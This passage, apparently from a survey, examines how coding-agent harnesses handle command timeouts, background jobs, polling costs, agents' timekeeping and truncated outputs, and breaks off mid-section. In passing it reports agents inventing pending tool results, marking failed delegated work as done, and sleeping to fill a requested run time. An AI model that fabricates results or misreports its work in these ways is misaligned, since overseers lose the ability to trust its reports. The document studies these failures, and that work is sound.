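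The same build would therefore finish in Goose or Aider without special handling, but mini-SWE-agent would kill it after 30 seconds. However, a command that hangs in Goose or Aider blocks the agent until a user or the task time limit ends the run.

These are defaults, and in some harnesses the model can choose a different value for each call. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes two versions of a shell tool. One reads its limit from a configuration file. The other, for Terminal-Bench 2.0, lets the model set the limit because the benchmark's commands range from instant ones to test suites that take several minutes. The model is advised to use 120 seconds if unsure. Letting the model choose is probably better for such a mixture, though it has to guess how long a command will take before running it.

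Per-call values probably also explain why two papers report different defaults for Codex. Zhu and colleagues report that a command continues in the background after about one second by default, while Yang and colleagues found a default of ten seconds.

The Codex version could be part of the answer. OpenAI raised the default in November 2025, and *Allow unified_exec to early exit (if the process terminates before yield_time_ms)*, a change to Codex's code from that month, gives the new value as ten seconds. It also lets the call return sooner if the command finishes, so trivial commands don't take ten seconds each. The first release of the Washington logs begins in September 2025, so it includes sessions from before the change. There can't be many, because GPT-5.2-Codex and newer models, all released after the change, account for about 91% of the Codex use in that release.

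A better explanation is that the models set shorter waits. *chore: align unified_exec* makes the wait an argument of each call, and *feat: add configurable write_stdin timeout* includes limits of 250 milliseconds and 30 seconds. Yang and colleagues' scripted server presumably omitted the argument and got the default. Zhu and colleagues observed real models, and if those models usually set the wait to about one second, the logs would look as if one second were the default. The average first call in their timing data took 0.7 seconds, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since most commands finish quickly anyway.

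OpenAI's *Config basics* lists the tool with these adjustable waits as a beta feature that is off by default, so some installations may use an older shell tool with other limits. The older tool can't explain much of the Washington data, where about 184,000 timed commands went through the newer tool and 6,100 through the older one. Anyone who reports a time limit for Codex should give the version, the tool and the value that the model requested.

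### Which commands survive

A command can also stop before it reaches any time limit because the agent or session that started it has ended. To test this, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that logs its start, a heartbeat every two seconds, any signals it receives and its normal end. The log provides a record of what happened that doesn't depend on reports from the harness or the agent. They ran the program on Windows in Claude Code 2.1.286 and Codex CLI 0.153.4.

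In Claude Code, every command the main agent launched ran to completion. The harness notified the agent when a command finished if the agent had used the harness's background mode, or if a foreground command had passed its time limit and moved to the background. It sent no notice for commands the agent had put in the background through the shell, because the shell returns at once and the harness has nothing left to wait for.

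The results were worse for sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work. When a sub-agent ran the test program in the harness's background mode, the program died as soon as the sub-agent returned, 2 to 6 seconds into its planned 150, and nobody received a notice. The program completed when the sub-agent used the shell's own methods: `&`, which tells the shell not to wait for a command, and `nohup`, which makes a command ignore the signal that a closing terminal sends.

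So the harness's background mode was the better choice for the main agent, which got a notice, but the worse one for a sub-agent, which lost the work. A model can't easily infer this from the tool's output. If a sub-agent started the 40-minute build in background mode and then reported back, the main agent could wait for a build that no longer existed.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), resuming a saved session restores unexpired scheduled tasks but never background shell commands.

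The Codex test ran the harness in headless mode, without a user interface, and used PowerShell, the Windows shell. Yang and colleagues compared the agent's answer about the program's state with the log.

| Launch in Codex | What the log showed | The agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the foreground | Died after 10–14 s of 100 s | "still running" |
| PowerShell `Start-Job` | Never started | "unknown" |
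| PowerShell `Start-Process` | Outlived the session and completed | "unknown" |
| `cmd start /b` | Outlived the session and completed | "still running" |
| `nohup` and `&` in Bash | Outlived the session and completed | "still running" |

The agent gave the same answer, "still running", for the foreground command, which died, and for two commands that completed. Judging by the timing, the tool probably returned after ten seconds, the agent gave its final answer, and the end of the headless session then killed the command. If so, the agent's answer was correct when it was written, but the command died moments later.

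These tests cover one version of each harness on Windows, where processes and signals work differently from Linux, so the same launches could turn out differently elsewhere. They still show that an agent needs to know how long its session will last before it leaves a job running. In headless Codex, the safe way to run the example build would have been as a separate process that wrote its output to a file.

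### When the report and the process disagree

A time limit is useful to the model only if the harness reports it correctly. Joshi tested his own desktop harness, Crewroom, and found that it did not. It reported that a command with a 3-second limit had timed out, but the command had kept running, finished its work and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

This result is wrong about the command and arrives 42 seconds late. A model that relies on it may run the command again, which is harmless for a search but could duplicate a payment or a database entry. A surviving child process could cause the delay, because a harness that kills only the shell and then waits for the output pipe to close will keep waiting while any child holds the pipe open.

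The timeout case comes from a single run, but a related fault appeared in all three runs of a test in which Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", yet the command finished and took effect. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still running one second after the harness had exited. Joshi scored only his own harness, in a mode that runs one request without a user interface, so the numbers don't measure how common these faults are in other harnesses.

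A harness can also list a command as running after it has finished. A user's report on Google's developer forum, *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands*, describes this happening in Antigravity with commands that had visibly finished in the terminal. The agent kept checking until the user cancelled it.

### How often calls don't return

Commands rarely hit a time limit in ordinary development work. Yang and colleagues examined 52,953 shell calls from a team of six developers and found that the harness had ended 81 of them (about 0.15%) at a time limit. A third of those 81 were loops the agent had written to wait for other work.

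The rates are much higher in public Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs, partly because the definition is broader. A call counts as "not returned" if it timed out, was terminated by the harness, moved to the background, or was still running when the harness reported back.

| Connection | Calls not returned | Runs with such a call | Calls with a known outcome | Leaderboard submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes | 0.7% | 8.5% | 138,587 | 19 |
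| Persistent shell session | 2.3% | 21.8% | 60,074 | 5 |
| Terminal multiplexer | 6.0% | 56.1% | 205,500 | 12 |
| Pseudo-terminal | 6.6% | 40.2% | 51,924 | 3 |

A small share of calls affects a large share of runs because each run contains many calls, on average about 28 with a known outcome. If 6.0% of calls failed to return at random, a run of 28 calls would have an 82% chance of containing at least one such failure. The observed share of runs, 56.1%, is lower, probably because slow commands cluster in certain tasks and some runs are short.

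The waiting times differ too much to conclude from the table that pipes are safer. For example, a healthy installation that needs 60 seconds counts as not returned in Terminus 2 with a delay of ten seconds, but as returned in Claude Code, which uses pipes and waits 120 seconds.

False returns, which closed input can cause, are also counted as good ones. They lower the rate of unreturned calls but don't help the agent. The submissions differ in their models and instructions as well as their connections, so some of the gap may come from agents that start longer jobs or choose shorter waits.

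A fair comparison would change only the connection and keep the model, tasks and waiting time the same. TRIPWIRE comes close to this for commands that prompt for input. In its tests, closed input led to slightly more false successes than a plain terminal.

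## Waiting for and monitoring background work

When a harness leaves a 40-minute build running in the background, the agent has to find out when the build ends and whether it succeeded. The agent can sleep for a guessed time and then check, poll the build at intervals, call a tool that blocks until the build ends, or do other work until the harness notifies it.

### From launch to result

The agent can start the build in the background, run `sleep 2400` and then read the build's log. The sleep command also has a time limit, so by default mini-SWE-agent would kill it, and Claude Code would move it to the background, leaving the agent with two processes to track.

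The agent also has to guess how long the build will take. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) argues that an agent can't determine this before a command starts, but that the running program often has the information. In its example, a compiler has reached file 40 of 66, but the harness has turned off the progress counters and the agent has piped the remaining output into `tail`.

An agent that polls checks a job repeatedly instead of guessing once when it will finish. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes a tool called `run_background_job` that returns a job number immediately. The agent calls `view_background_job` with that number to get the job's status and its output so far, and repeats the call until the status changes.

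Codex polls a running command by repeatedly calling `write_stdin` with no text until the command ends. It uses the same tool to type input. To measure how long commands really ran, Zhu and colleagues had to trace each one from its launch to its last `write_stdin` call. In their data, calls of over a minute took 61% of Codex's tool time, compared with 92% of Claude's. One reason is probably that Codex splits a long command across several calls.

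A blocking wait needs only one call if its time limit is longer than the job. Docker's `wait_background_job` returns the exit status and output when the job ends. Its default limit is 60 seconds, after which it returns the current output and the job continues. An agent that keeps the default needs 40 calls for the 40-minute build, as many as if it polled every minute. A longer limit reduces the number of calls, but the agent can't do other work while it waits.

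If the harness notifies the agent when a job finishes, the agent makes no calls while it waits. Docker's harness has an optional setting that does this by adding a message with the job's output to the conversation. Docker recommends the setting for builds and test suites but not for servers, which run until something stops them. The agent has to test separately whether a server is ready to accept requests.

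An agent can receive a notice only while its session is open. Docker's harness terminates all background jobs when the session ends, so an unattended agent that starts a build and then gives its final answer could lose both the build and the notice.

A job may also end before the agent asks to be notified. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task list on which an agent writes what it is waiting for and then ends its turn. A second agent, the Board Keeper, reads these entries and wakes the agents concerned. The system has a rule for events that happened before an agent started watching, so that the agent doesn't wait for them.

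### What polling costs

Each check sends the whole conversation to the model again. Let *T* be the length of the job and *p* the time between checks, both in minutes. The agent makes n = T/p checks. If the conversation has *C* tokens at the first check and each check adds *r* tokens, the model reads C tokens the first time, C + r the second time and C + (k − 1)r at check number *k*. The total is

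nC + r · n(n − 1)/2.

If the job is equally likely to end at any moment between two checks, the agent learns of it p/2 minutes late on average.

The first term is larger in most practical cases. With *C* at 60,000 and *r* at 500, the second term exceeds it after 241 checks, or about four hours at one check per minute.

With prompt caching, the price of checking on background work depends on how long the agent has waited. The provider stores its processing of the unchanged start of a conversation and charges less when the model reads that part again, but the stored copy expires. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a harness's wake-up tool, which assume that the copy expires after 300 seconds. They recommend two sleeps of about 270 seconds instead of one sleep longer than 300 seconds, and they discourage frequent polling.

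The table applies the formula to the 40-minute build. Its fourth column assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and that the cache expires after 300 seconds.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with caching | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every minute | 40 | 2,790,000 | 279,000 | 30 s |
| Check every 4.5 minutes | 9 | 558,000 | 55,800 | 2 min 15 s |
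| Check every 10 minutes | 4 | 243,000 | 243,000 | 5 min |
| One notice at the end | 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 | Close to zero |

Without caching, checking every ten minutes costs less than a tenth as much as checking every minute. Caching removes most of that saving because the cache expires before each ten-minute check. With caching, checking every 4.5 minutes costs about as much as a single notice, which arrives after the cache has expired. These figures leave out the text the model writes at each check, so they make polling look slightly cheaper than it is. Caching doesn't free space in the context window.

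In the logs of six developers, Yang and colleagues counted 2,910 commands that agents ran only to check whether a process was still running, about one for every 18 shell calls. Of the 81 calls that reached a time limit, 27 were loops in which agents waited for a build, a test pipeline or the output file of a background task.

A shell loop that checks for a file every five seconds uses fewer tokens than asking the model to check, because it uses none until the call returns. But the loop is also a long-running command, and it can reach the time limit before the job finishes. If it waits for a file that only a successful build creates, it will keep waiting after the build fails.

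In a small simulation by Hunt and colleagues, the cost of simple polling grew about 165-fold as the wait got longer, while the cost of their board stayed flat. An ordinary program that watched for the event cost even less. A program can easily detect when a build ends, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for agents to wait for events on simulated websites, such as a new message or a share price. One version of the harness had a tool that sleeps for a set time, and the other had a tool that watches the page and returns when a condition seems to hold or a timeout expires. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $4.65 and completed 56% of the tasks with the sleep tool, compared with $0.48 and 69% with the watching tool. The costs come from repeated model calls, as they do when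 an agent waits on a shell command.

### Wrong and missing signals

Polling works only if the reported status is correct. *Bug* describes a fault in Antigravity in which the agent set a wait shorter than the command needed, so the harness moved the command to the background and returned an identifier. Status checks on that identifier then returned "RUNNING" with no output, even after the command had finished.

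A second tool for reading the terminal also returned nothing for that identifier. The user reported freezes of five to ten minutes or more, several times per session. The user also said that the harness still listed some commands as running more than six hours after they had finished. The fault was intermittent, and the user could find no pattern. After cancelling, the user had to paste the output into the conversation so that the agent could continue.

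An agent can have a command write its output and exit status to a file, so that the agent can still read them if the harness loses track of the process.

A job can also have the opposite fault and die without sending a notice, as happened to background jobs started by Claude Code's sub-agents. An agent that relies only on the notice could then wait forever. Notices can also go missing while everything is still running. In another simulation by Hunt and colleagues, the Board Keeper never woke an agent by mistake but missed 3.6% of the wake-ups it should have sent. The wake-up instructions in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* allow for missing notices by using a long sleep as a fallback when the agent is mainly waiting for another signal. For the example build, one fallback check after an hour would add only one more reading of the conversation.

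An agent can correctly detect whether a process is running and still be wrong about whether the work is complete, because a running process may be stuck and one that has exited may have crashed. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness whose list of background tasks shows each task's running time and distinguishes "completed" from "failed" and "killed". This is more useful than checking only whether a process is running, although a "completed" task may still have produced the wrong output.

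Status labels that agents set themselves are weaker evidence of a task's outcome. Hunt and colleagues reviewed 16 real cases of one agent delegating work to another. Three had failed, but the board listed all three as done. This is predictable because their system doesn't enforce what "done" means. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate how often failed work is marked done.

SentinelBench includes 20 tasks to catch agents that report an event too soon. The event never happens in these tasks, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out.

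### Working while a result is pending

An agent that will be notified when a background job finishes can do other work in the meantime, but it has to remember which results it doesn't have yet. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 712 combinations of two or three independent tasks. When the agent calls a tool, the environment returns a message that the result isn't available yet. The agent can then wait or switch to another task, and it gets the result some turns later.

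The best of 19 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed 38.06% of the combinations, and GPT-5 completed 31.32%. GPT-4.1 scored 96.22 out of 100 for choosing the right tool. Weaker models often went on to the next step of the same task before the result had arrived, and some made up the values they were waiting for.

The scoring is strict because an agent has to make the expected calls as well as reach the right final state. GPT-4.1 reached the right state in 64.89% of the combinations. All the models are fairly old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. It is more useful to know that a model can invent a pending result, because it will probably not notice the mistake if the invented value looks reasonable.

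*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 tasks in which a main agent gives work to sub-agents. In one condition, the main agent keeps working and receives the results one at a time. In the other, it receives them together once every sub-agent has finished, which resembles a blocking wait. Nine models each attempted every task three times per condition.

Average success was 26.0% when results arrived one at a time and 29.7% when they arrived together. All nine models did worse with separate results, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points, and eight of them used more tokens. The sub-agents ran separately in each condition, so some of the difference for a single model could be chance, but a real effect is likely because all nine changed in the same direction.

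Zeng and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 100, how well the main agent handled one particular result in each task. The average was 8.6 for a duplicate report and 12.2 for a sub-agent's failure. A duplicate report is like a second notice for the same build, and the agent should do nothing in response. These averages include zeros for runs that ended before the result arrived, so they don't measure only how agents react. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every result raised their overall scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

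In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B received a validation report while another sub-agent still held the second set of plans. The model gave its final answer without waiting for those plans, and the resulting shutdown cancelled the sub-agent before it could deliver them. The model passed when it received all the results together.

### Stopping too early and not stopping

A reply without a tool call usually ends the turn, so an agent that says it will wait for a build may end its run by saying so. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which kept a coding agent running for tens of hours, found that the model often declared itself done and stopped. Each time, the harness sent an automatic message telling it to continue. After a few hours, the agent also became less active and often fell into idle loops. Hourly restarts helped prevent this, and files in the agent's workspace preserved its memory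 across them.

An automatic message to continue suits open-ended work but could harm an agent that has stopped for a good reason, for example by pushing one that is waiting for a notice back into polling. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) proposes that harnesses add a "waiting" state between running and finished, which would include the event or deadline that should resume the session. In 35,037 production sessions, the median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools, and most idle periods lasted between one and ten minutes. Many of these idle periods were waits for a person, so they don't show how often agents wait for commands to finish.

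Some agents never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Its analysis program reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them across 47 projects. Retries without a limit were the most common type, with 17 cases.

One project's code requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it can parse the answer. The code discards parsing errors, so if the model keeps returning malformed text, the code keeps making paid calls indefinitely. Most agent frameworks offer a limit on turns or retries, but a limit of ten turns on an inner agent doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent.

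The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but the share of agents that can get stuck is probably higher. Hou and colleagues looked only for loops visible in the code and excluded cases where an agent keeps acting without making progress, as with Antigravity's stuck status. A limit on how many times an agent can check a status without seeing a change would catch that case. On reaching the limit, the agent could look for other evidence or report that it can't tell whether the command has finished.

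### A model's sense of time

An agent needs some idea of how long things take to choose a sensible wait. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model receives tokens but not the time that passes between them. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that models can relate an amount of text to an amount of time, some much better than others. This could help a model estimate how long it has been writing, but it helps little with a 40-minute wait that adds one line to the conversation.

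*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measures how well agents judge and control their own running time, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The researchers tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. In one experiment, they asked each agent to work on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. In another, they asked agents to forecast their running time and compared the forecast with a separate run that had no time limit. In a third, they asked agents how long a finished run had taken, with and without timestamps and other time cues in the record.

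| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error when following a request | 2.86 times | 1.77 times | 1.18 times |
| Typical error of a forecast | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error afterwards, without time cues | About 2.6 times | 5.38 times | About 2.6 times |

GPT-6 Astra is good at keeping to a time but no better than Fable 5.1 at predicting one. All three models usually overestimate the time. Most of the difference in timekeeping remained when Fable 5.1 ran in Codex and GPT-6 Astra ran in Claude Code, so the harness explains little of it.

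The third experiment suggests a simple improvement, though it covered only 23 tasks and much of the error came from short questions. With the time cues left in, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. A tool that reported the elapsed time made all three models' answers almost exact. A harness could similarly add the current time and the time since the job started to every status report on background work.

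*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether agents call a tool again when their information is out of date. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the agents kept making mistakes even when they had timestamps.

An agent can run for the requested time without using it well. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent slept after it seemed to have finished, apparently to fill the requested period. An evaluator who sees a `sleep` command in a trajectory therefore can't assume that the agent was waiting for a job.

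The model's own speed also matters when events continue while it runs. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone whose clock keeps running while the model writes. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The harness adds new notifications to the conversation before each model call, so a model that thinks for a long time receives them late.

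GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed none of these timed tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time models spent writing, GPT-5 completed 34.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow replies therefore caused many of the failures, and a better sense of time alone wouldn't have prevented them. Some tasks also needed several actions within a short period, which was impossible because the harness allowed only one tool call per step.

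## Outputs too large for the model to read

When a background build ends, the agent still has to read its log, which may be longer than the model's context window. Suppose the 40-minute build prints 20,000 lines of 80 characters and fails on an error at line 9,000. The log has 1.6 million characters, or about 400,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. If the harness passes on only the first and last 15,000 characters, the model sees about 187 lines from each end, under 2% of the log, and misses the error.

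Without a limit, an output of this size can crash the harness, overflow the context window or make every later step more expensive. Even if the whole log fits, the model has to find one line among 20,000.

### A crash in a message buffer

A very large tool output can end a run before the model reads any of it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) describes this happening to coding agents that worked on machine-learning research tasks for up to eight hours. Their harness used Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, whose message reader had a default buffer of 1 MiB, or about a million characters. A single tool result, such as a training log or directory listing, could exceed this limit. The reader then crashed, and the agent's process died silently, hours into the session.

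The example build log would be large enough to cause this crash. Limiting the output shown to the model does not prevent the crash if the harness applies the limit after the message has gone through the buffer.

The team raised the buffer to 16 MiB and told the agents to summarise long outputs or pipe them through `tail`. Outputs above about 10 MiB still caused crashes. It would be safer for the code that reads the output to discard the excess and return an error to the model, so that no single command could end the run.

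### Overflowing the context window

In *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), an agent failed a small system-administration task because of one command. The agent had to append several items to a log file, and its script was reasonable except for a step that listed every file on the machine with `find /` and piped the list to `tee`, which writes text to a file but also prints it. The output was over 4 million characters, or about a million tokens, and the task ended with a context-limit error. Redirecting the list into the file would have printed nothing.

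Many outputs of ordinary size can also fill the context window together. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, used GPT-5 to classify failed runs from their last 20 steps. Context overflow was the main failure of Claude Sonnet 4, at 35.6% of failed runs, and endless file reading accounted for another 17.0%. These figures don't show how often current agents overflow, because they cover only failed runs and Sonnet 4 is an old model.

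Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, measured how overflow depends on the size of the window. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. When the harness did nothing about older results, the average overflow rates were:

| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
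|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 78.7% | 61.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 8.7% | 12.1% |

This happened even though the harness cut every tool result to 24,000 characters, or about 6,000 tokens. At that length, 21 results nearly fill the larger window.

### What long outputs cost

Because the model rereads the conversation at every step, an output of 30,000 characters (7,500 tokens) adds 375,000 input tokens over the next 50 steps. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, these cost as much as 37,500 uncached tokens.

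Most outputs are much smaller than a big build log. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published runs by two models in two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The median result had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness, and only about 1% of results were that large. File edits produced more text than logs did because the editing tools print part of the changed file back to the model. Edits made up 29.9% of the steps but 51.8% of the output.

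The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs, while the average size of the results explained 4%. This is partly because the cost is calculated as a sum over steps. The collection also left out runs that reached their step limit, and an agent that keeps rereading a huge log is more likely to reach it. Still, a limit on output size that saves a few thousand tokens could easily raise the total cost if the agent then needs extra steps to find the missing text.

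### How much harnesses show

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan read the code of seven agent frameworks for *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026). Two frameworks cut long results at a fixed character position, and three passed on the full result, so the context window still had to hold it. The researchers found only one component, for shell output, that cut at whole lines and notified the model of the cut.

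Research harnesses also vary. Examples include those in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), on engineering simulations; *ProgramDistill* (2026), in which agents rebuild web applications; and *CHI-Bench* (2026), a healthcare administration benchmark.

| Harness or library | Most it shows of one result | Lines of the example log |
|---|---|---|
| langchain-core 1.6.12 | 500 characters | 6 |
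| Two harnesses in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* | 10,000 characters | 125 |
| smolagents 1.26.0 | 20,000 characters | 250 |
| *ProgramDistill* | 20,000 characters, then pages of 15,000 on request | 250 |
| Fan and colleagues | 24,000 characters | 300 |
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters | 1,250 |
| *CHI-Bench* | 100,000 characters, then a file | 1,250 |

The library langchain-core keeps only the start of a result, while smolagents removes the middle. A build log often starts with the settings and ends with the outcome, so keeping both ends is a reasonable default. Keeping only the end would lose an early error that caused all the later ones. Under any of the limits in the table, the model would not see an error at line 9,000.

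There is little evidence about which output limit is best. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 software tasks, with one run per task in each of two configurations. The interval for the difference in cost ran from -19% to +6% in one configuration and from -20% to +53% in the other. The records kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so they don't show whether any output reached the 30,000-byte limit. An earlier version of the paper treated the unchanged costs as evidence that truncation had no effect.

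### Cuts that the model doesn't know about

If a harness removes the middle of the build log without a notice, line 187 is followed directly by line 19,814, and the model may conclude that nothing went wrong in between. With a notice, the model can see that the log is incomplete, and advice on how to see the rest gives it a next step to try.

In the runs that Kumar and Pandey examined, 518 results included a truncation notice, and 468 of those notices gave advice, such as searching with `grep -n`. The agent's next action was a narrower query after 76.9% of the notices with advice, compared with 44.0% of the 50 without it. Advice probably helps, although the two groups may also have differed in their harnesses and commands.

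Some agents ignore warnings that an output has been truncated. *APEX-SWE* (2026) includes tasks in which agents diagnose software faults from logs. Ignored truncation warnings made up 15% of the failure signals on these tasks, and unfiltered log queries made up another 14%.

Sehgal and colleagues found that their own harness, in which an agent looks for the cause of faults in records of Linux kernel activity, was silently cutting tool results. The tools return JSON, a text format with named fields, and the fields come in a fixed order. The harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and each cut left invalid JSON. One list of containers reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. The largest prompt used 5.75% of the context window, so there was room for the missing text.

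The agent gave 40 to 55 correct answers out of 60 on faults whose evidence was in the list that survived the cut, and 0 to 24 on the others. To test whether the cut was responsible, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then restored the cut. They also tried the cut with the fields in reverse order, which hid the list containing the culprit.

| Condition | Correct answers | Median tool calls | Median results cut | Input tokens |
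|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired harness | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | Baseline |
| Cut restored | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | +5% |
| Cut restored, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | +14% |

Accuracy didn't fall in the last condition, although they had predicted it would. The process at fault was the busiest in the record, so it appeared at the top of every sorted table the agent made. The cut therefore led to extra work instead of wrong answers.

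An agent may not recover from a cut output if it has no other source of evidence. In a record from a deployed system with 21 containers, the culprit did not stand out, and the cut removed all 128 entries of the list that contained it. The agent found the culprit in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness, which returned complete results, and in none of 5 runs with the cut. These are few runs, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the missing text and how much from the lack of a notice about it.

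Cutting an output between records avoids some of the damage. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded results, the old method broke every result above the limit, while a method that kept whole rows broke none.

### Saving the full output to a file

Joshi proposes that every tool result should be non-empty, limited in size and kept for later retrieval, though his own harness didn't fully meet this rule when he checked it. The harness in *CHI-Bench* saves each long result to a file and gives the model the start of the text and the file's path. If the build log were saved this way, the agent could search for the error and print the surrounding lines in one or two calls. With plain truncation, it might have to run the 40-minute build again.

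The model still has to open the file or ask for the next page, and often it doesn't. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examines the logs of a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. In these logs, agents never requested the second part of a result that was too long. The logs come from a single program, so this may not hold elsewhere.

An instruction in the prompt can help some models. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that look up records. With one added line in the prompt, six agents fetched the second page in 65% to 100% of runs. The same line raised the rate by at most 4 percentage points for 16 others.

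These results are compatible with the narrower queries in Kumar and Pandey's data, because searching again is different from asking for the next page. Agents may therefore do better with a file they can search using ordinary shell commands than with numbered pages.

A saved file can also lead the agent to the wrong evidence. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues tested this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) with PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator whose reports can run to 846,800 characters. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running simulations. In one condition, the harness put the report, shortened to 100,000 characters if necessary, into the conversation. In another, it left the report in a file and gave the agent a table of contents.

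When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open it in 42% to 60% of runs. Instead, they usually read a smaller output file that they had asked the simulator to create, which gave the same values with more digits. In one case, the report gave an acidity of 2.751 and the smaller file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the extra digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750, which was wrong.

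To isolate the effect of the file, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued the same run twice, once with the report in the conversation and once with it in a file. GPT-5.2 answered 280 of 393 questions correctly with the report in the conversation and 243 with it in a file, a loss of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no clear overall loss.

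They then tried several repairs. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| How GPT-5.2 got the report | Accuracy | Runs in which it saw none of the report |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 67.7% | 0% |
| In a file | 63.3% | 57.0% |
| In a file, with an instruction to round correctly | 59.5% | 55.1% |
| In a file, with an instruction to answer from the report | 66.8% | 0% |
| In the conversation if it fits, otherwise in a file | 67.9% | 5.3% |

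The rounding instruction didn't help, so poor rounding alone doesn't explain the loss. A harness that saves outputs can show results that fit and name the file with the authoritative values, which are the two repairs that worked.

### Filtering with a pipe

An agent can avoid most long outputs by printing less. For example, `make 2>&1 | grep -in error` runs the build and prints only the lines containing "error", with their line numbers. The `2>&1` sends standard error through the pipe too, so compiler errors don't bypass the filter. The search finds an error on line 9,000 if the message contains that word, but it misses a failure described in other words.

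A pipe also hides the build's exit status. If `make | tail -n 50` returns 0 for a failed build and the last 50 lines don't mention the failure, the model will probably assume the build worked.

`set -o pipefail` makes Bash return a non-zero status if any program in the pipe fails, so a failed build piped to `tail` no longer looks successful. However, a successful build piped to `grep` still looks like a failure if `grep` finds no match. `head` exits after printing the first lines, and the next program that writes to the closed pipe receives a signal that normally ends it. As a result, `make | head` can stop the build partway, and `pipefail` may then report a failure that the filter caused.

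`tail` also prints nothing until the build ends, so an idle limit such as Gemini CLI's would stop a build that is running normally. Telling agents to pipe through `tail`, as Liu and colleagues did, therefore helps protect against huge outputs but works poorly for long commands.

It is safer to write the log to a file first:

`make > build.log 2>&1; echo "status $?"; tail -n 50 build.log`

This prints the build's own status and the last 50 lines of its output, and keeps the rest for a later search. The agent should still run a build this long in the background.

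### Summarising a long output

A cheaper model can read the log and pass on a short summary. Unlike a fixed cut, the summary could include the error on line 9,000, but only if the cheaper model can read the whole log and identifies that line as important.

Kumar and Pandey derive a simple condition for when a summary saves money. If the summary is very short compared with the output, it pays for itself when

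n > w / c,

where *n* is the number of steps left in the run, *w* is the cheaper model's price per input token and *c* is the main model's price per cached token. With prices of $0.15 and $0.30 per million tokens, the threshold is half a step. Reading the example log once with the cheaper model costs $0.06, while keeping it in the main conversation costs $0.12 at every later step.

When Kumar and Pandey recalculated the costs of the 600 runs, the savings from cutting long outputs and from summarising them with a cheaper model differed by at most 0.17 percentage points. The case for summarising over cutting therefore depends on whether summaries preserve more useful information, which Kumar and Pandey didn't measure.

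### Removing or summarising old results

A long conversation can fill the context window even when each output is limited, so many harnesses also shrink older results. Fan and colleagues compared four methods with doing nothing. The first replaces old results with short placeholders, and the second also stores the originals for recall. The third has the model summarise the older conversation. The fourth is a combined method that starts removing results at 60% of the usable window and summarises only if the conversation still exceeds 85%.

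Averaged over the four models, the results on SWE-bench Verified were:

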